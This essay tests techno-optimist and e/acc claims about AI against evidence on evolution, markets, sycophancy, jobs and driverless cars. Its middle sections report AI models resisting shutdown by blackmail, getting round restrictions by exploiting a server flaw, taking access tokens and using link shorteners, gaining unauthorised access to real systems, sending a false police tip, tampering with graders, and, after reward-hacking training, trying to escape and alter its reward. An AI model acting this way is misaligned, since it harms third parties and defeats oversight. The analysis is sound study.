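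Economists have their own versions of the argument. Armen Alchian suggested in 1950 that firms need not be good at calculating, because those that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit their drivers with foresight. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict which road will stay busy, and that the traffic will shift if the stations move. Three years later Milton Friedman compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each leaf had worked out how to catch the most sunlight. He argued that competition leaves firms that behave as if they maximised profits.

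Neither economist gives us a reason to expect safety. Petrol stands for profit in Alchian's story, so safe AI companies will outlast the others only if safety is profitable, which Verdon has to show separately.

Verdon might object that nobody can forecast an economy in such detail. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist whose views on central planning resemble Verdon's, argued in his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* that theories of very complex systems can predict only general patterns. Nobody can use the theory of natural selection to predict which species will exist in a million years, but the theory does rule out horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals, or dogs being born without a hind paw because breeders had cut it off their ancestors. Such predictions are weak, but they can fail, so the complexity of society is no reason to accept a theory that rules out nothing.

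In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody knows yet. He admitted that this makes its effectiveness hard to test, because we can't check whether competition found the best answer if we don't already know what that is. He thought we could still compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't.

### What Fisher's theorem leaves out

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* names variance as a feature that is supposed to produce growth. Verdon and bayeslord base their preference for free markets over central control on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their wording, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They therefore object that heavy regulation suppresses variety.

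In a simple example of the theorem, a field holds equal numbers of two plant strains, thrifty and greedy, and every plant copies itself exactly. Each thrifty plant leaves 1 descendant and each greedy plant leaves 3. Average fitness is 2, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 1. *Host–parasite coevolution* gives a form of the theorem in which the gain from natural selection in one generation is the variance divided by the average, which here is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Counting the plants confirms this. Three quarters of the next generation are greedy, so if each strain keeps reproducing at the same rate, average fitness rises to 2.5. If the strains had left 1.5 and 2.5 descendants, the variance would have been 0.25 and the gain only 0.125.

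But the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness. Fisher's clearest wording, which Gardner (2017) quotes in *The purpose of adaptation*, refers to the increase "ascribable to natural selection". The notes omit that qualification. Gardner shows why it matters with a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but make everyone worse off as they spread.

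The plants can behave in the same way. Suppose the greedy strain does well by taking water from its neighbours. By the time it fills three quarters of the field, the soil is so dry that every plant leaves one fewer descendant, so a thrifty plant leaves none and a greedy one leaves 2. The average is now 1.5. Natural selection raised it by 0.5, exactly as the theorem requires, and the drier soil lowered it by 1.

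Fisher knew this perfectly well. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points out that ten pages after the theorem Fisher gave a fuller equation, which in words is

change in average fitness = gain from selection − deterioration of the environment − effect of crowding

Fisher expected deterioration to cancel most of the gain, and thought evolution in other organisms was probably a more important cause of the deterioration than changes in climate. An industry could end up like the plants if each firm gains by cutting corners and all of them lose public trust as a result.

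Applying the theorem to products instead of plants raises further difficulties. Fitness in the theorem means leaving descendants, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model is probably the number of people who use or copy it. The theorem doesn't imply that a model which spreads is good for its users. Variance in fitness is also not the same as variety, since a thousand very different chatbots that sell equally well have no variance in fitness. A law that made sellers pay for harm would increase the variance in fitness between safe and dangerous products, and by the theorem selection for safety would speed up. So an advocate of strict liability, or even of licensing, could cite Fisher as reasonably as Verdon does.

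The theorem also depends on inheritance, because only differences that parents pass on contribute to the gain. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is a first attempt to adapt the mathematics to AI systems that design their own successors. It warns that an advanced AI may design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation.

### The same premise with the opposite conclusion

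Fisher's theorem also appears in the best-known evolutionary argument that AI is dangerous, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that competition will select among AI systems. He argues that natural selection needs only three conditions, and that AI will meet them all: systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. In his view, a company whose AI is instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" will tend to beat a rival whose AI may never break it, because it has more options. Similarly, an AI that is awkward to switch off because a business has come to depend on it will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they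 behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of humans.

The economist Tyler Cowen responded within weeks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, and he objected that people recommend and copy the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please us, at least for a while. Verdon made much the same objection when Fridman put Hendrycks's argument to him, saying that humans are doing the selecting and run the models that are useful to them.

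Verdon and Hendrycks both expected AI products to compete and the more successful ones to spread. This has happened, but both were nearly certain it would, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and neither can count it as support. They disagree about which traits make an AI successful, and knowing that selection occurs doesn't help us decide who is right.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the most careful version of the reply about dogs in *The Selfish Machine?*. Dogs also meet Hendrycks's three conditions, yet most are gentle because people control which dogs breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection produces selfishness when it is blind, and that so far humans decide which AI systems to build, release and discard. But they think human selection can also produce dangerous AI, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select its AI systems for killing. They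 also accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one case. If AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, they think the danger would be grave.

This gives the comparison with dogs a falsifier, though people disagree about how close we are to observing it. In a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry argued that three scientists who had warned of evolving AI were overstating how near the feral stage is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that with so much at stake, uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions. Probably the most useful suggestion comes from Rana and Singh (2026), who propose in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that people agree on measurable thresholds for when an AI system has become able to evolve by itself. Until they do, Verdon can attribute almost any incident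 to bad training instead of counting it against the comparison.

Breeders also have an advantage that AI developers may lack, since a puppy can't find out what the breeder is looking for. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a test at OpenAI this year in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Boudry and Friederich reply to such worries that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so natural selection can't have made it selfish. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, but it doesn't help Verdon, whose argument depends on buyers being able to tell good systems from bad ones.

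Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, have also built the kind of model Cowen asked for. In their model, AI systems of the same family share software and hardware, so one fault can bring down many of them at once. Humans then decide which to restore. A family that spends some of its resources on helping humans grows more slowly in normal times, but it recovers better after a failure if humans favour the systems that helped them. Selection can therefore favour helpfulness even though the systems are not motivated by kindness.

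The policy works only under certain conditions. Selection favours no helpfulness at all unless people can tell helpful systems from selfish ones with some minimum accuracy. The same happens if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. Checking up on AI takes effort, and people who don't bother enjoy most of the benefits anyway, so the checking may die out. Selection can also favour some helpfulness, but not enough for humans to survive. A model can't establish what will happen, but in this one Verdon and Hendrycks are each right for some values of the variables, so they could in principle settle part of their argument by measuring those variables.

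### What the claim about products forbids

Verdon's claim about liable sellers, unlike his claim about growth, could be shown to be false. It implies that an unsafe AI product will not keep gaining customers for long if buyers know the dangers and courts make the seller pay for the harm. A product that kept gaining customers for years under those conditions would falsify the claim. A test would need to specify how many years, which Verdon doesn't do.

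The history of other technologies gives his hypothesis some support. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed hard for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to lower its standards. But both industries had strict regulators throughout, and Boudry and Friederich list regulation among the things that made competition work. Their examples therefore support markets combined with regulation, whereas Verdon wants the market to produce safety without heavy regulation. We can't tell from aviation whether the market would have done so.

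*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) makes a theoretical case as well. It shows that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned one, if some weighted average of the AI companies' aims comes close to what the user wants. For example, a doctor might consult models from several drug companies, each biased towards its own drug. The biases cancel out if every relevant company takes part. But a bias that all the companies share would remain. If every chatbot company earns more when people spend longer talking to its chatbot, every weighted average of their aims includes a bias towards longer conversations.

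*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested the effect of competition by training language models to win over simulated audiences. Training models to sell products to simulated customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing claims by 14%. Training them to win votes or attention had similar side effects, even with instructions to stay truthful. Simulated customers can't sue or warn their friends, so the experiment indicates only what competition selects for without the forces that Verdon relies on.

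### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with whatever they said. People posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded someone for giving up medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

An accelerationist can fairly claim this as a success. OpenAI fixed the problem in three days without a regulator having to act, and few government agencies have ever moved that fast. This fits what Boudry (2025) had written two months earlier in *The Selfish Machine*, that companies rush to fix chatbots that behave dangerously.

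The cause of the problem is less comforting, because customers' preferences helped to produce it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was off, but the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. A public outcry then led OpenAI to correct the fault. Hendrycks had predicted this kind of fault in 2023, when he wrote that rewarding AI for answers people like could make it tell them what they want to hear. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that AI has no urge to dominate us, likewise predicts that selection for usefulness will produce slavish systems that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

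Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to flattering AI advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the same AI again. This directly challenges the market-selection argument, because participants preferred the product that served them worse.

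When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought the old one back for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That looks like customers losing interest, although users who didn't pay had already lost access to it. The episode suggests that competition quickly corrects faults that are embarrassing and easy to see, but it is much weaker evidence about faults that customers enjoy.

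### Buyers with something to lose

Businesses come closer than private users to the buyers Verdon has in mind, because they answer to their clients for what the AI does and can often check its work. In McKinsey's survey *The State of AI in 2025*, nearly a third of respondents said that inaccurate AI output had caused problems for their organisation, and inaccuracy was one of the risks that companies most often tried to reduce. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee to the Australian government because a report it had prepared partly with AI cited sources that didn't exist. An experience like that gives a firm good reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer things up.

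The hypothesis holds up quite well where its conditions are met, but these buyers want only a limited kind of reliability. A company soon notices if an AI's code doesn't run or its references are false. It can't easily find out whether the same model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried, and it has little reason to pay to find out if the harm would fall on others. People who worry about catastrophe are mostly worried about those situations.

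### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued too. In late 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of its former value.

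The reading most favourable to Verdon is that Character.AI's unsafe product harmed people, the company faced lawsuits, and its investors lost nearly everything. Other AI companies will have noticed. But the lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the company's failure. It had lost its founders to Google in 2024 and faced much larger competitors, so it might have failed anyway.

The way it happened also differs from Verdon's account. He expects customers to leave an unsafe product, but Character.AI still had around 20 million monthly users a year after the first lawsuit made the news. Most of the pressure came from bereaved parents, courts and politicians. The bankruptcy came two years after the first lawsuit, and the service is to carry on under its new owner, though without the accounts of under-18s. Verdon's prediction held if "for long" means five years, but failed if it means one.

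### Where a defender could put the blame

Even if an AI product with a terrible safety record grew for years, Verdon could keep his hypothesis by giving up one of the assumptions behind it.

Verdon could say that buyers didn't know the facts. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman pointed out that markets don't always have perfect information, and Verdon replied that this is why we need freedom of speech and information. That excuse is acceptable if we can check it separately, for instance by seeing whether sales fall once the facts come out. In the flattery experiments, though, the missing fact was that the advice was bad for the people who liked it, and free speech may not be enough to convince them. Verdon's prediction about auditors has come only partly true. Outside organisations do test leading models, but one of the best known, METR, is a non-profit funded by donations rather than by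 fees from customers who want proof.

He could also say that the seller wasn't really liable. He writes that deployers are liable "or should be", so he may be describing the law or proposing one. If he is proposing one, his hypothesis applies only after governments pass and enforce a fairly demanding law, and the present market can't test it. Even then, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives a firm worth $1 billion no more reason to avoid an accident that costs $1 trillion than one that costs $1 billion. Insurance could help by making riskier firms pay higher premiums, but in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies.

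The remaining assumption is that the harm falls on the buyer or the seller. If a company's AI helps it deceive the public, the company may be happy with the product, and *Moloch's Bargain* notes that the public usually bears the harm unless a court finds the company liable. Economists have accepted for about a century that markets handle this kind of harm badly, so a defender could reasonably treat it as an exception. But that would be a major concession, because most of the people whom a catastrophe would kill will have had no say in buying or selling the AI that caused it, and if it killed everyone, no court could hold the company liable.

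## Which techno-optimist claims can be tested, and how have they fared?

Andreessen relies much less than Verdon on physics or natural selection. His main evidence is that machines have made people richer for three centuries and that the people who feared them have often been wrong. He draws many claims about AI from this history. Some are consistent with any outcome, but others could be contradicted by payroll records or crash reports. A fair amount of this evidence is available three years after he published the claims.

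### Trends and laws

Andreessen's claim that markets and innovation form a machine that "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward" is as safe from refutation as his claim that technology can solve any material problem. Taken literally, "continuously" would let one bad year refute it, but Andreessen takes his figures for record jobs and wages from 2019, "before the temporary COVID disruption". If temporary slumps don't count, no slump can refute the claim, because one that has ended was temporary and one that hasn't may still turn out to be.

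Popper discussed this way of reading history in *The Poverty of Historicism*, his 1957 book against theories of historical destiny. He distinguished laws, which hold everywhere and at all times, from trends, which describe one stretch of history and last only as long as the conditions behind them. His example was population growth, which might go on for thousands of years and then change within a decade. South Korea's population grew for some seventy years and began to shrink around 2020, which contradicted no scientific law.

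A trend can still support a forecast if somebody explains what drives it and checks that those causes are still present. Andreessen's explanation is that technology lowers prices, buyers spend what they save on new things, and businesses hire people to make those things. The last step matters most for AI, because it assumes that businesses will need people for the new work. For three hundred years they did, since no machine could do everything a person could. In the a16z essay, Andreessen considers an AI that replaces all existing labour and then the labour in the new industries too, and answers that the cycle would repeat. He is extending the trend to a case where businesses no longer need people for the new work.

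He also calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to make sure that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" comes true. A law would hold without such effort, so the appeal makes sense only if acceleration is a trend that could stop without it.

### "It doesn't have goals"

Andreessen calls it a category error to think that AI, which isn't alive, could have goals. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this kind of mistake famous in 1949 with the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the university is. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is, so seeing more buildings won't correct his mistake.

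If "this AI wants something" is a mistake of that sort, no observation of AI can count for or against that statement. An AI system that emptied its owner's bank account against orders would still be mathematics running on a computer, just as every murder is also a sequence of chemical reactions. Because the conceptual claim rules out no behavior, it can't reassure people who are afraid of what AI might do. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that a target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, since it corrects its course by signals from the target. Such a torpedo can sink a ship even though it isn't alive.

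Andreessen argues that AI "will not kill us" because it is "not alive". This inference depends on a forecast, roughly that AI systems will not pursue goals against their users' instructions. Developers have been collecting evidence on this for some time.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic had models from several companies handle the email of an invented firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The models threatened to expose him in up to 96% of trials, depending on the model. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and reports that its newer models no longer do it. An accelerationist can fairly reply that the model was acting out a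 familiar story in a scenario designed to leave it few other options. That explains where the behaviour came from, but the forecast was about whether it would occur. The fix is better evidence for Andreessen, because Anthropic found the fault in the laboratory and seems to have removed it.

The evidence from 2026 involves real websites. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off.

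In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems after testers wrongly told them that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring, but most of those transcripts contained no sign that the model had reached the internet, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done there.

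Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them:

- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It read the code of a script on the server, found a flaw that let it run commands there, and finished its calculation that way.
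- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form, submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.
- Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, on a page that described no suspect.

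The best defence of Andreessen is that these were errors that reveal no motive, and it works well for the police tip. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions banned logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms, and Anthropic believes the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The confirmation page was an ordinary misunderstanding.

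The defence works much less well for the university server. An error usually stops when somebody corrects or blocks it, but a system with a goal looks for another route, as Mythos Preview did when it exploited a security flaw. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Several models used link-shortening services to get round a length limit that Anthropic had imposed as a protection.

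A defender can still point out that the user wanted the calculation, and that nothing in the October cases suggests Claude had purposes of its own. This is a fair objection to fears of the killer robots seen in films. But researchers who worry about catastrophe have argued since at least 2008 that an AI can be dangerous without purposes of its own if it pursues its task and treats people's restrictions as obstacles. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that resists being switched off because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

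An Anthropic experiment bears on how such a tendency could arise unintentionally. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where a model had cheated, or could have cheated, to score well. According to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, that model tried in simulations to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations' infrastructure and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before the training nor the released models behaved comparably. Andreessen had called the idea that AI might develop such motives "a superstitious handwave". The experiment identifies a cause of this behaviour that researchers can introduce and presumably remove, which is encouraging. However, over 10% of the environments Anthropic had been using for ordinary training turned out to have problems such as cheating, broken tasks or faulty settings.

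The strict form of the forecast has therefore already failed. A weaker form, that AI systems will rarely override instructions and do little damage while their developers are watching, has held up so far. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact of the October cases as minimal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a check of recent tests run inside the company's own containment tools found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. But the weaker forecast depends on how capable the systems are and how closely people watch them, whereas Andreessen's argument from the nature of AI was supposed to hold for any AI.

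### Jobs and wages

Andreessen's boldest claims are about work. He says that technology will never destroy jobs and that it raises wages, and he cites 300 years of history as proof of the claim about wages. A sustained fall in the share of people with jobs while the economy grew would count against the first claim. A test of the second can start with the wage record for those 300 years.

The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Wages caught up later, so an optimist can call this a delay, but it lasted for most people's entire working lives. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied a smaller case in the United States, where telephone companies replaced operators with dialling equipment from the 1920s onwards. Young women as a group kept finding work, in offices and restaurants,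 but the operators employed when the machines arrived were more likely to be in worse-paid work or to have stopped working ten years later. This episode doesn't contradict Andreessen's claim about total jobs, and many more like it wouldn't either.

He makes his strongest claim in the manifesto, where he writes that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology", given a properly free market. David Ricardo's 1817 theory shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 letters or draw 100 plans in an hour, and a person can write 5 letters or draw 2 plans. For each plan drawn, the AI gives up 10 letters and the person gives up only 2.5. So the person should draw plans and leave the letters to the AI.

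Suppose an hour of the AI's time costs a dollar. The AI can draw in a fiftieth of an hour the two plans that take the person a full hour, so nobody will pay the person more than two cents an hour to draw them. Ricardo's theory implies that some work will still be worth hiring the person for, but the wage may be too low to live on. The economist Noah Smith, who is optimistic about jobs, accepts this. He thinks people could stay well paid because computing power will be scarce, making an hour of AI time cost far more than a dollar. He may be right, but the claim is then a forecast about the price of computing rather than a guarantee, and people can at least check the forecast.

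The best-known evidence so far on AI and jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with occupations in which it can do very little. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. A November 2025 update put the figure at 16%. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work, and there was little sign of them where AI assists the worker. Pay hardly changed.

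Critics have objected mainly to the timing, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring, beginning with juniors. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hits all of a firm's workers equally, and they found the same pattern after excluding technology companies. Higher interest rates could still have hit junior programmers harder than junior accountants at the same firm, so these checks don't rule out the objection.

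Other researchers have found little or no effect on the labor market. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after the arrival of the personal computer or the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on earnings or hours. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They did see signs that young people were finding jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often, but that result was barely statistically significant.

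None of this refutes Andreessen's claim. American unemployment was 4.4% at the end of 2025, up from 3.6% when ChatGPT came out, and about four in five Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs, close to the highest share in two decades. Fewer openings for beginners in some occupations is compatible with his claim, but it is also what we would expect early on if the claim were false. Most of these figures come from years when workers used AI mainly as a chatbot, so they are a poor guide to what happens when businesses hand whole tasks to agents.

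### The missing runaway leader

Many early warnings about AI involved a fast takeoff, in which one system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, improves faster as a result, and leaves every rival behind. Verdon doubted in 2023 that this would happen. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected.

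David Sacks's core argument, in a post quoted by Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was that the leading models were clustering, overtaking one another and specialising. He counted five American companies at the frontier and called the situation "Goldilocks", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He also wrote in the post that models needed heavy prompting and constant checking, and that fears of mass job loss were overhyped. Lichtenberg took up this part in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025). Most of these claims described conditions in August 2025, but they can be treated as predictions that those conditions would last.

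| Sacks in August 2025 | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading models perform about equally well | Broadly true of released models |
| Companies keep overtaking one another | Still true |
| Five American companies compete at the frontier | Three are clearly in front: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| Models specialise, and none becomes all-knowing | Doubtful, since each leading company's main model is good at coding, mathematics and much else |
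| Open models offer most of the capability cheaply | Roughly true, with the best of them Chinese and some months behind |
| Models need heavy prompting and checking | Much less true of prompting, since agents now work alone for hours; checking still matters |
| Fears of mass job loss are overhyped | Not refuted, though young workers in exposed occupations may be losing out |

Sacks did fairly well, especially on competition, but he inferred too much from it. If one company had achieved a rapid takeoff, its rivals could not have kept overtaking it. Companies did keep overtaking one another, so none had achieved a takeoff by August 2025. This doesn't show whether one will do so later.

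A close race counts against some pessimists more than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, thought a small team might suddenly overtake the whole world. Hanson's expectations fit much better with several large companies improving at a similar pace over many years. But *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published four months before Sacks's post, put the leading company only three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In that scenario, explosive progress started in 2027, once AI had taken over AI research. A close race in 2025 was about as likely under that scenario as under Sacks's view, so the likelihood ratio between them is near 1.

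More useful evidence comes from inside the leading laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, as a takeoff would require. If that research sped up sharply, outsiders might not notice at first, because they compare released models and the companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Sacks sensibly added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", but with that caveat his post no longer predicts anything about 2027.

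### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" compares the real world with a hypothetical one in which AI arrived sooner, which nobody can observe. But researchers can measure parts of the comparison, such as whether an AI product hurts fewer people than what it replaces and how much use of it a delay would prevent.

Driverless cars are the best case, and Andreessen lists car crashes among the causes of death that AI can fix. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figure covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five American urban areas up to the end of June 2026. It implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with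 the 1,026 or so predicted by Waymo's model of human driving. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

Waymo made the calculation itself. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company starts from police reports in the areas where its cars drive and applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be over 70%. The comparison leaves out motorways. It also can't account for every difference, such as the time of day, and the five areas get practically no snow, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes.

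An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In Austin, though, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

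Some critics argue that the comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it sets new cars full of expensive sensors against the average car on the road, which may be old. They think the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports this criticism, along with a warning from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that such summary figures can be used as publicity and play down odd failures and minor incidents. Both points are reasonable, but neither would be enough to turn an 82% reduction into an increase.

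These numbers allow a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million of those miles between the end of March and the end of June. If a regulator had kept them off the road for those three months, and people had driven the same distance instead, one would expect about 155 more injury crashes. People who argue for caution about driverless cars should take those crashes into account. The effect on deaths is still too small to measure, because at the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

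So in this case slowing AI probably does hurt people. But Andreessen claimed that any slowdown would lead to deaths, and at least one driverless-car company would have done better to go slower. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Most proposals for a pause also concern training the most powerful general models, which would leave Waymo's existing cars on the road. To apply Andreessen's claim to those models, one would have to estimate how many people would die because of a few months' delay in, say, medical research, and subtract the number of lives the delay would save, but he gives neither estimate.

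### Earlier false alarms

Andreessen's broadest argument is that people always panic about new technology. He writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all caused fear, and recommends Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper scares. On his argument, if those alarms were false, the alarm about AI probably is too. But he concedes in the a16z essay that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. Past alarms therefore give at most a starting probability that this one is false, and that probability depends on which alarms one counts.

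An archive of silly scares leaves out the warnings that were right, and someone could compile an archive of those too. In 1925 Alice Hamilton, a physician at Harvard, warned that lead in petrol would poison the public, but the United States did not ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars until 1996. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of thalidomide because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. The drug injured about 10,000 babies elsewhere but very few in the United States, so slowing this technology plainly saved people from harm.

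Perhaps the fairest class of warnings to examine is those from people who build the technology. Accelerationists like to cite one false alarm from this class, about the early language model GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, then released it that November without any obvious disaster. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and calculated, correctly, that it would not. In 1954 their successors calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. They had treated one form of lithium as inert, but it reacted, and the explosion reached 15 megatons and spread fallout over inhabited islands. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses the two calculations together, remarks that one would not want to stake the world on that success rate.

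Even the most favourable count of past technologies leaves some risk. Suppose 50 technologies as important as electricity have arrived and none has wiped out humanity. If we knew only that record, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would give a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, that the next one will wipe out humanity. The rule is crude, and we know other things about AI, but a clean record of that length cannot by itself support a much lower figure.

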